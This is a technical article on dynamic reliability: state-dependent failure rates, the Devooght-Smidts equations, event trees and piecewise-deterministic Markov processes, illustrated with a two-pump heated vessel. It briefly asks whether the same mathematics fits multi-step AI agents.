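# Probabilistic dynamics and dynamic reliability: failure rates that depend on the state of the system, and whether they fit AI agents

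## Why a failure rate may depend on the state of the system

Dynamic reliability is the branch of reliability engineering that studies systems in which equipment failures and physical conditions influence each other. For example, when a cooling pump stops, the liquid around it warms, which makes the next pump more likely to stop. Engineers developed the theory mainly for nuclear reactors, but it applies wherever failure means that a temperature, pressure or water level has entered a critical region. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) says this is the case in many industrial systems, especially in power generation. The task is to find the probability that the system enters the critical region within a given period, when the failure rates change during that period.

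A similar loop may exist in AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. Each step produces text, files and sometimes mistakes that affect the next one. If these raise the chance of failure, as heat does for a pump, the same mathematics might describe both systems.

### Hazard rate and survival

Reliability theory began as a tool for nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers to set profitable rates, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

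The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability of no failure up to time $t$. If a thousand identical pumps start work together, it is roughly the fraction still running at time $t$. The hazard rate $h(t)$, or failure rate, is the probability per unit time of failing at time $t$, given no failure before then. If 400 pumps remain and 4 of them fail in the next hour, the hazard rate is about 4/400, or 0.01 per hour, because the 600 pumps that failed earlier are no longer counted.

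Either function determines the other. Survivors drop out at the rate $h(t)$, so $dS/dt = -h(t)\,S(t)$, and since every pump works at the start,

$$S(t) = e^{-H(t)}, \qquad H(t) = \int_0^t h(u)\,du.$$

$H(t)$ is the accumulated hazard. While it is small, it nearly equals the chance of having failed by time $t$. For example, an accumulated hazard of 0.06 means a 5.8% chance. It can grow past 1, so it is not a probability.

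The simplest case is a constant hazard rate $\lambda$. The probability of surviving to time $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the lifetime follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. A pump with a constant rate of 0.001 per hour lasts 1,000 hours on average. It does not age, so after 5,000 hours of service it is as likely to get through the next day as a new one. For real machines, this is wrong early and late in life. Their failure rates tend to follow a "bathtub" curve, which starts high but falling, stays flat for a long stretch, and rises as parts wear out. NIST notes that most units spend most of their lives on the flat stretch, which is why a constant rate is such a common default.

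The bathtub curve describes how the hazard depends on age. The hazard can also depend on temperature, and test engineers routinely make use of this. A very reliable part rarely fails in a test of practical length, so they test it at high temperature and convert the results to normal conditions. For failures caused by chemical reactions or diffusion, they often use the Arrhenius equation, in which the speed-up depends on the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the underlying process responds to heat. In NIST's worked example, raising the temperature from 25 °C to 125 °C makes failures occur 133 times faster if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts, and 17,597 times faster if it is 1.0.

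In a test chamber the engineer holds the temperature steady. In a working plant it goes wherever the equipment sends it.

### A pump in warming liquid

Suppose a pump has a hazard rate of 0.001 per hour at 20 °C, and the rate rises exponentially with temperature $T$:

$$h = 0.001 \times e^{0.05\,(T-20)} \text{ per hour.}$$

Over 100 degrees this multiplies the rate by 148, close to the milder of the two Arrhenius figures, so the sensitivity is realistic. Now let the liquid start at 20 °C and warm by 1 °C per hour. After $t$ hours the hazard rate is $0.001\,e^{0.05t}$, and the accumulated hazard is

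$$H(t) = \int_0^t 0.001\,e^{0.05u}\,du = 0.02\,\left(e^{0.05t}-1\right).$$

| Hours | Temperature | Hazard rate per hour | Accumulated hazard | Survival | Survival at the fixed 20 °C rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 °C | 0.0010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 °C | 0.0027 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 60 °C | 0.0074 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 80 °C | 0.0201 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

For the first day the two models barely differ. By hour 60 the pump has a 32% chance of having failed, compared with 6% if the rate is held at its 20 °C value, and the last ten hours account for about two-fifths of the accumulated hazard. Using the average temperature of 50 °C still underestimates the chance of failure, at 24%, because the failure rate grows exponentially with temperature and so rises more in the hours above 50 °C than it falls in the hours below.

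So far, temperature has affected the pump, but with two of these pumps on one vessel, the pumps also affect the temperature. While both run, the liquid stays at 20 °C. When one fails, the liquid warms by 1 °C per hour and the other pump has to work in it. The second pump has a 25% chance of failing before hour 60 if the first fails at hour 5, and a 1.3% chance if the first fails at hour 50. Averaged over all possible times of the first failure, the probability of both pumps failing within 60 hours is about 1.1%. Treating the pumps as independent, with a fixed failure rate, gives 0.34%, less than a third of that.

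### What counts as the state

A description of the vessel must include its mode and its process variables. The mode is the discrete configuration of the components, such as both pumps on, one pump failed, or a valve stuck open. The process variables are continuous quantities such as temperature, pressure or liquid level. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that reliability work needs both because differential equations cannot account for sudden random changes of regime, and a Markov chain over discrete states can represent gradual physical change only by dividing it into coarse steps.

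The standard teaching example is a heated tank. *Predictive maintenance for the heated hold-up tank* (de Saporta and Zhang, 2012) uses it to test a method for timing repairs. Two inlet pumps and an outlet valve control the liquid level, and a heater warms the liquid. A controller switches the pumps and the valve whenever the level crosses a setpoint, a threshold on a process variable that triggers a control or protection action. The tank can run dry, overflow or overheat. These are its three top events, the system-level failures whose probability the analyst wants. The failure rates of the pumps and the valve depend on the temperature, which depends on the liquid level, which in turn depends on the positions of the pumps and the valve. The transition rate, the probability per unit time of passing from one mode to another, therefore changes continuously even while no component changes state.

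Much of the theory assumes the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, the past does not improve predictions of the future. Whether a model has this property depends on what the modeller includes in the state. For the two-pump vessel, recording only that one pump is running is not enough. A pump that has run alone for 50 hours sits in liquid at 70 °C, and its hazard rate is twelve times that of a pump whose partner failed a minute ago. If the state also includes the temperature, the model no longer needs the time of the first failure, because that time affects the future only through the temperature.

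### Event trees, fault trees and their limits

The usual tools of probabilistic risk assessment leave process variables out. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond: the system works or it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that accident sequence. A fault tree runs the other way, from one system failure down through "and" and "or" gates to the component failures that could produce it. The two fit together. In the procedure that a University of Idaho textbook sets out, the analyst turns to a fault tree when a branch of the event tree has no known failure probability. (In this older practice "top event" has other uses too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, applies it in its glossary entry *Top event* both to the headings across an event tree and to the starting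 point of a fault tree.)

Engineers call these methods static because the logical formula behind the tree does not change with time, as *Probabilistic calculations as a function of time* (Signoret, 2017) explains. *A Simulation Model for Dynamic System Availability Analysis* (Deoss and Siu, 1989) considers static methods appropriate for many problems, including how a system's availability changes over time, so long as its components are completely independent. Components that interact over time, through a shared repair scheme or through process variables, need a different method.

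In the two-pump vessel, an "and" gate multiplies 5.8% by 5.8%, which treats the failures as independent and leaves out temperature. The tree can instead use a higher failure probability for the second pump, given that the first has failed. Replacing the second 5.8% with about 19% gives the correct result, but the only way to find that number is to average over the timing of the first failure and the heating that follows, which means solving the dynamic problem first. The alternative is to split the branch by time, with one branch for a first failure in hour 1, another for hour 2, and so on. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches an event tree in which branching occurs continuously, the central object in the theory of Devooght and Smidts (1992).

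Event trees are also restrictive because they list the safety systems in a fixed order, while in a real transient the physics and the random failures together determine what happens first. Izquierdo, Melendez and Devooght (1996) proved that classical event trees follow rigorously from the dynamic theory only if all transitions are setpoint transitions, which depend only on the momentary values of the process variables. A relief valve opening at a given pressure is a setpoint transition, but a pump seizing at a random moment because it has been running hot is not.

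Static trees can overstate the danger as well as understate it. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* lists avoiding *conservative* static approximations, which err on the side of caution, as one of the advantages of dynamic methods. If the vessel's second pump fails at hour 58, an "and" gate records the cooling system as lost, and many analysts would count the vessel as lost too, although the liquid may need several more hours to reach a dangerous temperature. The size and direction of the error depend on how fast the process moves compared with the length of the mission.

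Not every control system needs dynamic methods. NRC's *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2007) lists features that event and fault trees may not handle, including several top events, logic loops, circuits with memory, and a long delay between a fault and the top event it causes. Where failures interact less, according to the report, the conventional approach may be adequate. The report offers a proof of concept and does not set out to show that dynamic methods will change the predicted frequencies much, though it cites earlier literature showing that they may.

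### How the field arose

The static method came to reactors from aerospace. NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree tools by 1971, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted figures to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. In March 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's advisers. Rasmussen planned to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The resulting study, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975 and was criticized so harshly that the NRC disavowed its executive summary. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation,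 and event trees and fault trees became the standard method.

Doubts about applying them to systems with control loops began in the late 1970s. Probability theorists and engineers, working mostly separately, developed parts of an alternative. In probability theory, *Optimization of piecewise-deterministic Markov models* (Davis, 1984) described a class of random processes that move deterministically between jumps. Some jumps happen spontaneously, such as a pump failure, and others happen whenever the process reaches a boundary, such as a controller acting at a setpoint. In engineering, Tunc Aldemir published a method in 1987 for building Markov models of process control systems by dividing the range of the process variables into cells.

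Devooght and Smidts followed in 1992 with equations for the probability that a reactor is in a given physical state and a given component state at a given time. Component failures, control actions and human errors could switch the reactor from one deterministic path to another. In the abstract of *Probabilistic dynamics* (1994), Smidts later traced the work to a feeling that classical safety assessment "ill-treated" the dynamics and their interaction with random change. At a 1992 NATO workshop, 33 specialists agreed that dynamic methods deserved faster investigation but reached no strong consensus on when an analyst should use them.

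The engineers' theory overlaps heavily with Davis's processes. According to de Saporta and Zhang, Devooght introduced a subclass of these processes for nuclear use, and François Dufour and Yves Dutuit later brought the general class into dynamic reliability, in work they presented in 2002. In *Piecewise deterministic Markov processes and dynamic reliability* (2008), Zhang, Dufour and colleagues then combined the general class with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities by generating many random histories.

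The field has several names because of these two origins. *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Cooperating Digital-Based Systems* (Brissaud, Smidts and colleagues, 2010) uses "dynamic reliability" and "probabilistic dynamics" interchangeably and treats the theory of continuous event trees as the formal framework of both. The three names are nearly synonymous for the core theory, but "dynamic reliability" also covers loosely related methods, such as event trees that a computer branches at discrete time steps. Industry adopted little of this work. Zhang and colleagues found that reliability engineers were still interested in the theory but not really convinced that the available methods could handle their working problems. Brissaud and colleagues cite the theoretical nature of the approach and the lack of a general software platform as reasons for the limited adoption.

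## The equations for the probability of each state over time

Averaging over the time of the first failure was enough for the two-pump vessel, because that time determined the temperature. A plant with many components and several process variables needs equations that average over every possible history at once. Devooght and Smidts derived theirs from the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, an identity that holds for every Markov process. A process that goes from one state to another must be in some state at any chosen time in between. To get the probability of going from the first state to the last, the equation therefore multiplies the probability of reaching each intermediate state by the probability of going from there to the last state, and adds up the products.

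The identity becomes a forward equation if the intermediate time is just before the end. This equation gives the probability of each later state, starting from a known initial state. If the intermediate time is just after the start, the identity becomes a backward equation, which gives the probability of one outcome, such as overheating, from every possible starting state.

### A balance over a short interval

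Let $x$ be the process variables and $i$ the mode. In mode $i$, the process variables change at the velocity $dx/dt = f_i(x)$. The system moves from mode $i$ to mode $j$ at the transition rate $p(i \to j\,|\,x)$, and the total rate of leaving mode $i$, $\lambda_i(x)$, is the sum of these rates over all other modes. The unknown is the density $\pi(x,i,t)$, where $\pi(x,i,t)\,dx$ is the probability that at time $t$ the system is in mode $i$ and its process variables are in a small region of size $dx$ around $x$.

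If temperature $x$ is the only process variable, the probability that the system is in mode $i$ with a temperature between $x$ and $x+dx$ changes in three ways over a short time $\Delta t$.

- **Transport.** Warming carries probability in through the lower edge of the slice, in the amount $f_i(x)\,\pi(x,i,t)\,\Delta t$, and out through the upper edge, in the amount that the same product has at $x+dx$. The net change per unit of width is $-\partial(f_i\pi)/\partial x$ times $\Delta t$.
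- **Loss.** A system in the slice leaves mode $i$ with probability $\lambda_i(x)\,\Delta t$, which removes $\lambda_i(x)\,\pi(x,i,t)\,\Delta t$.
- **Gain.** A system at the same temperature in another mode $j$ switches to mode $i$ with probability $p(j \to i\,|\,x)\,\Delta t$, which adds $p(j \to i\,|\,x)\,\pi(x,j,t)\,\Delta t$.

Two transitions within the same interval have a probability of order $\Delta t^2$, which vanishes from the balance as $\Delta t$ shrinks. Dividing by $\Delta t$ gives the differential Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, here for any number of process variables:

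$$\frac{\partial \pi(x,i,t)}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\big(f_i(x)\,\pi(x,i,t)\big) - \lambda_i(x)\,\pi(x,i,t) + \sum_{j\neq i} p(j\to i\,|\,x)\,\pi(x,j,t).$$

Each mode has one such equation, and the gain terms link them. In *A unifying formulation of the Fokker-Planck-Kolmogorov equation for general stochastic hybrid systems*, Bect (2008) interprets such equations as a conservation law in which transitions act as a sink in one place and a source in another. Any probability that leaves one mode enters another, so the total stays at 1.

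The velocity stays inside the derivative because trajectories can bunch together. If vessels with one pump warmed more and more slowly as they approached 60 °C, those that had started warming at different times would collect just below 60 °C, and the density there would rise without any transition.

Bressloff and Faugeras (2014), in *On the Hamiltonian structure of large deviations in stochastic hybrid systems*, use the same equation for neurons. The voltage across the cell membrane takes the place of the reactor's temperature, and the modes are the open and closed states of ion channels. The rates at which the channels open and close depend on the voltage, and the channels in turn affect the voltage.

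For the two-pump vessel the equation has an exact solution. Let the mode be the number of working pumps. In mode 2 the liquid stays at 20 °C and the first failure comes at 0.002 per hour, twice the rate of a single pump, so the probability of still being in mode 2 is $e^{-0.002t}$. In mode 1 the liquid warms by 1 °C per hour and

$$\frac{\partial \pi(x,1,t)}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial \pi(x,1,t)}{\partial x} - \lambda_1(x)\,\pi(x,1,t) + 0.002\,e^{-0.002t}\,\delta(x-20), \qquad \lambda_1(x) = 0.001\,e^{0.05(x-20)}.$$

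The Dirac delta $\delta(x-20)$ puts all the gain at exactly 20 °C, since every vessel enters mode 1 at that temperature. Writing $s = x-20$ for the number of hours of warming, the solution for $0<s<t$ is

$$\pi(x,1,t) = 0.002\,e^{-0.002(t-s)}\; e^{-0.02\left(e^{0.05s}-1\right)}.$$

A vessel at 60 °C must have lost its first pump 40 hours ago. The solution multiplies the probability that both pumps lasted until then, the rate at which one of them fails at that moment, and the probability that the other survives 40 hours of warming. Summing the density over all temperatures at hour 60 gives a 10.2% probability that exactly one pump is working. The probability that both are working is 88.7%, so the probability that both have failed is 1.1%, which matches the earlier result from direct averaging.

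### What the equation assumes

The transition rates can depend only on the current values of $x$ and $i$. If a pump's wear depends on how long it has run hot, the analyst has to add the wear to $x$ as another process variable, or use the extensions described in "Delays, memory and digital components".

Transitions are instantaneous and do not change $x$. A pump failure changes how fast the liquid warms, but the temperature does not jump. Between transitions, the starting point of the process variables fully determines their trajectory. Brissaud and colleagues relax this last condition by adding "deviation" variables that drift at random, such as the leak through a closed valve or the error of a temperature sensor.

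Every random transition must have a finite rate. This excludes a controller that always acts at a setpoint, because its rate is zero until the setpoint is reached and infinite there. Brissaud and colleagues use a rate of $1/\Delta t$ in their computations, which makes the action certain within one time step. The theory of piecewise-deterministic Markov processes, covered in the next section, treats this case exactly.

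The vessel also shows that the density need not be smooth, since all of mode 2's probability is at a single temperature. In *Characterization of the marginal distributions of Markov processes used in dynamic reliability*, Cocozza-Thivent, Eymard and colleagues (2006) handle such cases with a weaker form of the equations, which constrains averages over the distribution without differentiating it. They prove that the distribution over modes and process variables is the only solution, and describe uniqueness as the difficult part. Uniqueness matters for computation because, if there were other solutions, a numerical method could converge to the wrong one.

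The equations also assume, less obviously, that the possible trajectories form measurable sets, meaning sets that can be assigned a probability. Aldemir (2007) used a simplified model of a boiling water reactor to show that this assumption may fail in systems of practical interest to nuclear engineers. The calculated probabilities can then be inaccurate when the analyst divides time and the process variables into steps, so Aldemir proposed guidelines for choosing the steps.

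### The same balance along whole trajectories

The differential equation, which describes how the state probabilities change at each instant, has an equivalent integral form that describes the system from one transition to the next. The integral form is closer to how an accident unfolds.

Let $g_i(t,u)$ be the point that the process variables reach after a time $t$ in mode $i$, starting from $u$. The probability of making that journey without a transition is

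$$S_i(t,u) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda_i\big(g_i(s,u)\big)\,ds\right),$$

the survival function of the previous section with the hazard accumulated along the trajectory. For the remaining pump, starting at 20 °C, its values are the survival column of the earlier table.

The outgoing density $\psi(x,i,t) = \lambda_i(x)\,\pi(x,i,t)$ is the rate at which systems leave mode $i$ at the point $x$ at time $t$. The ingoing density $\varphi(x,i,t)$ is the rate at which they enter it there. Systems that leave mode $j$ at $x$ go to mode $i$ with probability $p(j\to i\,|\,x)/\lambda_j(x)$, so

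$$\varphi(x,i,t) = \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{p(j\to i\,|\,x)}{\lambda_j(x)}\;\psi(x,j,t).$$

In the vessel at hour 60, the ingoing density of mode 1 (one working pump), summed over all temperatures, is 0.0018 per hour and the outgoing density is 0.0006 per hour, so mode 1 is still becoming more likely.

A system found at $(x,i)$ at time $t$ has either been in mode $i$ since the start or entered it at some earlier time $\tau$, at some point $u$, and travelled from there to $x$ without another transition. Therefore

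$$\pi(x,i,t) = \int \pi(u,i,0)\,S_i(t,u)\,\delta\big(x-g_i(t,u)\big)\,du + \int_0^t\!\!\int \varphi(u,i,\tau)\,S_i(t-\tau,u)\,\delta\big(x-g_i(t-\tau,u)\big)\,du\,d\tau.$$

Here the delta functions discard every starting point whose trajectory does not arrive at $x$ at time $t$.

*Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Cyber Security Risk Analysis in Nuclear Reactors* (Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts, 2022) extends the state beyond equipment to include the latest actions of an attacker and of the plant's operator. Its version of the integral equation has one more gain term, for mode changes that these actions cause. The actions can change the process variables only by changing the mode, for instance by shutting down a pump.

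### An event tree that branches continuously

The integral equation has $\pi$ on both sides, because the ingoing density of one mode depends on the densities of the others. Solving it by repeated substitution sorts the histories by their number of transitions:

$$\pi = \pi^{(0)} + \pi^{(1)} + \pi^{(2)} + \dots$$

The first integral above is $\pi^{(0)}$, the term for systems that have had no transition. Substituting $\pi^{(0)}$ into the ingoing density gives $\pi^{(1)}$, for systems with exactly one transition, and substituting $\pi^{(1)}$ gives $\pi^{(2)}$.

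Consider one sequence of modes, $i_0 \to i_1 \to \dots \to i_n$, with transitions at the times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$. Let $x_0$ be the initial value of the process variables and $x_k$ their value at $t_k$. The sequence contributes

$$S_{i_0}(t_1,x_0)\;p(i_0\to i_1|x_1)\;S_{i_1}(t_2-t_1,x_1)\;p(i_1\to i_2|x_2)\cdots S_{i_n}(t-t_n,x_n),$$

integrated over all the possible transition times. Like the probability of a path in an ordinary event tree, this is a product, but its factors depend on when the earlier branchings happened, through the values $x_k$. A path with two transitions therefore stands for a whole surface of branches, one for each pair of times. This is the continuously branching event tree of Devooght and Smidts.

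For the vessel the series ends after three terms, since only two pumps can fail. At hour 60 they are the 88.7%, 10.2% and 1.1% found above. The last of them is

$$\int_0^{60}\!\!\int_{t_1}^{60} 0.002\,e^{-0.002t_1}\;S_1(t_2-t_1,\,20)\;\lambda_1\big(20+t_2-t_1\big)\,dt_2\,dt_1 .$$

With repairs, the series has infinitely many terms, but the later ones shrink quickly. If no mode has a total transition rate above $\Lambda$, the probability of $n$ or more transitions in a time $T$ is at most the probability that a Poisson variable with mean $\Lambda T$ is $n$ or more. For a maximum rate of 0.01 per hour and a 60-hour mission, the probability of four or more transitions is at most 0.34%.

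An error of 0.34% may be too large to ignore. An accident that needs four failures appears only in the fourth and later terms, and if its probability is one in a million, the error would be far larger than the probability itself. The analyst also can't simply list the branches, because there are too many. If the mission is split into 60 one-hour intervals, there are 1,770 ways to put two transitions in different hours and 34,220 ways to put three, for every sequence of modes. The numerical methods in later sections are largely ways to avoid this growth in the number of branches.

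### When an ordinary event tree is exact

The integrals over time are why Izquierdo and colleagues could recover classical event trees only for setpoint transitions. The process variables follow a fixed trajectory between transitions, so the starting point and the outcomes so far determine when the variables will reach each setpoint. Each integral over a transition time then reduces to a single moment, and the product of rates and survival factors reduces to a product of ordinary probabilities.

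For example, suppose a vessel warms by 1 °C per hour from 20 °C. At 60 °C a relief valve should open, but it sticks once in 100 demands. At 80 °C a standby pump should start, but it fails once in 50. The vessel reaches 60 °C at hour 40. If the valve opens, the warming slows to 0.5 °C per hour and the vessel reaches 80 °C at hour 80. If the valve sticks, the vessel reaches 80 °C at hour 60. The events on each of the tree's four paths therefore happen at fixed times, and the probability that both devices fail is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. If the pump is less reliable after the faster warming, the analyst can give that branch a different failure probability and the tree is still exact.

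Suppose the vessel also has a circulation pump that may seize at any time, and that the liquid warms faster when it does. The demand on the standby pump can then come at any time in a continuous range, rather than at one of two times, so no finite tree can represent the possibilities exactly.

Many real actions fall between these cases. For example, an operator may respond to an alarm after two minutes or after ten. Izquierdo and colleagues also extend the event-tree approach to such actions, with approximate formulas for transitions that occur a random time after the system reaches a setpoint.

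The theorem therefore suggests that a static analysis is safest for an accident that consists mainly of protective devices working or failing on demand. It is weakest where equipment has to keep running for hours in conditions that earlier failures have made worse.

### Why the process variables cannot be averaged out

An analyst who cares only about the mode might hope to remove $x$ from the equations. Let $P_i(t)$ be the probability of mode $i$, whatever the values of the process variables. Adding up the differential equation over all $x$ eliminates the transport term, which only moves probability around within a mode, and leaves

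$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = -\bar\lambda_i(t)\,P_i(t) + \sum_{j\neq i}\bar p_{ji}(t)\,P_j(t), \qquad \bar\lambda_i(t) = \frac{\int \lambda_i(x)\,\pi(x,i,t)\,dx}{\int \pi(x,i,t)\,dx},$$

where $\bar p_{ji}(t)$ is the average of $p(j \to i\,|\,x)$ over $\pi(x,j,t)$ in the same way.

These equations look like the forward Kolmogorov equations for a system with a finite number of states, which *Instantaneous Failure, Repair and Mobility Rates for Markov Reliability Systems* (2025) applies to a wind farm. In the simplest such model, the initial probabilities and a table of fixed rates are enough to predict the probability of each state at any later time. Here, as in Bect's more general treatment, the effective rate $\bar\lambda_i(t)$ is the mean of $\lambda_i(x)$ over the possible values of $x$ at time $t$, given that the system is in state $i$. Calculating that mean requires $\pi(x,i,t)$, so the analyst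 must solve the full equation before writing down the reduced one.

In the vessel example, a fixed failure rate of 0.0035 per hour for the remaining pump gives the correct probability of losing both pumps by hour 60. An analyst with 60-hour records from many such vessels might well estimate this rate.

| Hour | Effective failure rate of the remaining pump, per hour | Both pumps failed, full equation | Both pumps failed, fixed rate of 0.0035 |
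|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0017 | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| 40 | 0.0032 | 0.33% | 0.52% |
| 60 | 0.0060 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.0147 | 6.1% | 2.9% |

Using the fixed rate more than doubles the estimated risk of a 20-hour mission and halves that of a 100-hour mission. Letting the rate vary with time, as in the second column, corrects these estimates but still does not describe any particular vessel, because the remaining pump's hazard rate depends on when its partner failed. The rates in that column also depend on which pumps were working when the mission began. If every vessel had started with one pump out for maintenance, the effective rate at hour 60 would be 0.0201.

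The mean covers only the vessels that still have one working pump, so the hottest vessels, which lose their second pump soonest, drop out of it. Without this selection, the effective rate at hour 60 would be 0.0065 instead of 0.0060.

Bressloff and Faugeras describe a case in which the rate does become constant. In their model, the modes switch much faster than the continuous variable moves, and the system starts near a stable point from which it rarely escapes. The probability distribution around that point soon becomes nearly unchanging, and from then on the chance of escape per unit time is constant.

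The vessel's effective rate also levels off, near 0.0155 per hour, but only after well over 100 hours, because the temperatures take that long to reach a steady distribution. A fixed rate is a good approximation if, after each transition, the process variables reach a steady distribution well before the next failure is likely. For example, if the liquid warmed to 60 °C within minutes of the first failure and stayed there, the remaining pump would have a hazard rate of 0.0074 per hour almost from the start.

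### Working backward from failure

The forward equation gives the probability that the system is in a given state at time $t$. This differs from reliability, because a system may leave the safe region and come back. *Instantaneous Failure, Repair and Mobility Rates for Markov Reliability Systems* likewise distinguishes availability, the probability of working at time $t$, from reliability, the probability of working throughout the period up to $t$. A vessel that overheated at hour 30 and has since cooled would count as safe at hour 60 when measuring availability, but as failed when measuring reliability.

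The forward equation can still give the reliability if the analyst permanently removes probability as soon as it leaves the safe region, as Bressloff and Faugeras do with an absorbing boundary. The probability left inside at time $t$ is then the survival function, and the flow across the boundary at $t$, $f_i\pi$ summed over the modes, is the probability density of the first exit time.

The backward equation reaches the reliability directly. Let $R(x,i,t)$ be the probability that a system starting at $(x,i)$ stays in the safe region for a time $t$. In the first short interval $\Delta t$, it either stays in mode $i$ and moves to $x+f_i(x)\Delta t$, or switches to some mode $j$. Its chance of surviving a total time $t+\Delta t$ is the chance of surviving a further $t$ from wherever it then is:

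$$R(x,i,t+\Delta t) = \big(1-\lambda_i(x)\Delta t\big)\,R\big(x+f_i(x)\Delta t,\,i,\,t\big) + \sum_{j\neq i}p(i\to j\,|\,x)\,\Delta t\,R(x,j,t).$$

Subtracting $R(x,i,t)$, dividing by $\Delta t$ and letting $\Delta t$ shrink gives

$$\frac{\partial R(x,i,t)}{\partial t} = f_i(x)\cdot\nabla R(x,i,t) + \sum_{j\neq i}p(i\to j\,|\,x)\,\big[R(x,j,t)-R(x,i,t)\big].$$

At time zero, $R$ is 1 everywhere in the safe region, and it is always 0 on the boundary in any mode that carries the system outward. The equation for $R$ is the adjoint of the forward equation. The velocity is outside the derivative, and the sum is over the modes the system could go to, whereas the sum in the forward equation is over the modes it could have come from. For a mission of length $t$, $1-R$ is the committor, the probability that the top event occurs before the mission ends, starting from a given state. Methods for simulating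 rare failures use the committor to guide the simulation.

One time variable, $t$, is enough because the rates do not depend on the date. *Optimal resetting strategies for search processes in heterogeneous environments* (2023) uses the same condition to replace the start and end times with their difference when deriving a backward equation for a randomly moving searcher. If the pumps aged, $R$ would also depend on their age at the start.

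The mean time to failure, $m(x,i)$, is the integral of $R$ over all $t$. Integrating the backward equation in the same way leaves $-1$ on the left, since $R$ falls from 1 to 0:

$$f_i(x)\cdot\nabla m(x,i) + \sum_{j\neq i}p(i\to j\,|\,x)\,\big[m(x,j)-m(x,i)\big] = -1.$$

The equation no longer contains time. It holds only if the mean is finite, and the mean is infinite if the system has some chance of staying safe forever.

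For the vessel, let the safe region be all temperatures below 100 °C, and let the liquid warm by 5 °C per hour when neither pump works. Solving the equation once gives the mean time to overheating from every state, including these five:

| Working pumps at the start | Temperature at the start | Mean time until 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 °C | 568 hours |
| 1 | 20 °C | 68 hours |
| 1 | 60 °C | 32 hours |
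| 0 | 20 °C | 16 hours |
| 0 | 60 °C | 8 hours |

Devooght and Smidts (1996) used the adjoint formulation in this way to relate the outcome of a transient to its initial conditions. The outcome can be a reliability or the damage caused by crossing a safety boundary. For expected damage, the right-hand side of the last equation becomes 0 and the boundary value becomes the damage done by crossing at that point.

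Both equations have an unknown for every mode and value of $x$ considered, so which one takes less computation depends on how many times each must be solved. One forward solution gives the probabilities of any number of outcomes from a single starting condition, while one backward solution gives the probability of a single outcome from every starting condition. Comparing the chance of overheating after 50 different initiating events therefore takes 50 forward solutions or one backward solution. Finding the probabilities of all three top events of the heated tank from one starting state takes one forward solution or three backward solutions.

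The backward approach saves the most work when the analyst wants only a mean time. *First Passage processes in cellular biology* (2015) notes that the time-dependent backward equation is not necessarily easier to solve than the forward one, but that it yields the mean time without solving the time-dependent problem.

A mean time to failure can be misleading, however, when the hazard rate is not constant. An exponential lifetime with a mean of 568 hours would give a 10% chance of failure within 60 hours. The vessel's chance of reaching 100 °C by then is 0.69%, nearly fifteen times smaller, because a pump must fail first and the liquid must then heat up. The chance of losing both pumps is 1.1%, but in about four of every ten histories where both fail, the liquid is still below 100 °C when the mission ends.

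## Piecewise-deterministic Markov processes

The equations of Devooght and Smidts require every transition to have a finite rate, which rules out a controller that always acts at its setpoint. Piecewise-deterministic Markov processes (PDMPs) can model such controllers. A PDMP follows differential equations between jumps, and it jumps either at random times or on reaching a boundary. Davis (1984), in *Lectures on Stochastic Control and Nonlinear Filtering*, starts from the piecewise-linear processes of Gnedenko and Kovalenko, whose continuous variable moves in straight lines between jumps. One such variable is the wait facing a new customer in a queue, which falls steadily as the server works and jumps up whenever somebody arrives. Davis replaces the straight lines with solutions of differential equations, so the variable can also be a temperature or a pressure.

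### Flow, intensity, kernel and boundary

Let $z=(x,i)$ be the state, made up of the process variables $x$ and the mode $i$. Three ingredients define how it changes.

- The flow $\phi(t,z)$ is the state that the system reaches from $z$ after a time $t$ without a jump. The mode stays the same, and $x$ follows $dx/dt=f_i(x)$.
- The jump intensity $\lambda(z)$ is the rate of random jumps, written $\lambda_i(x)$ in the previous section.
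- The kernel $Q(z,\cdot)$ is the probability distribution of the state immediately after a jump from $z$.

In a reliability model, the failure and repair rates of the components determine both the intensity and the kernel, as Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis for piecewise deterministic Markov process*. If a pump fails at 0.003 per hour and a valve at 0.001 per hour, the intensity is 0.004 per hour, and three-quarters of the jumps are pump failures.

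Each mode also has a range of allowed values of $x$. When the flow reaches the edge of the range, the process must jump at once, and the kernel at that point gives the distribution of the new state. The points where the flow leaves the range form the *active* boundary. Mercier and Roussignol, in *Sensitivity Estimates in Dynamic Reliability*, describe a tank with no active boundary. The filling rate falls to zero as the level nears the top, and the emptying rate falls to zero as it nears the bottom, so the pump reverses only at random, at a rate that depends on the level.

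As an example of an active boundary, suppose the two-pump vessel has a safety switch that should cut off the heat at 60 °C. With one pump working, the liquid warms by 1 °C per hour and the switch fails once in 50 demands. With neither working, the liquid warms by 5 °C per hour and heats unevenly, and the switch fails once in 10 demands. In both modes the temperature range ends at 60 °C. If the switch works, the system jumps to a mode in which the liquid cools. If it fails, the system jumps to a mode whose range extends to 100 °C.

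Let $t^*(z)$ be the time that the flow takes to reach the boundary from $z$. The probability of no jump up to time $t$ is

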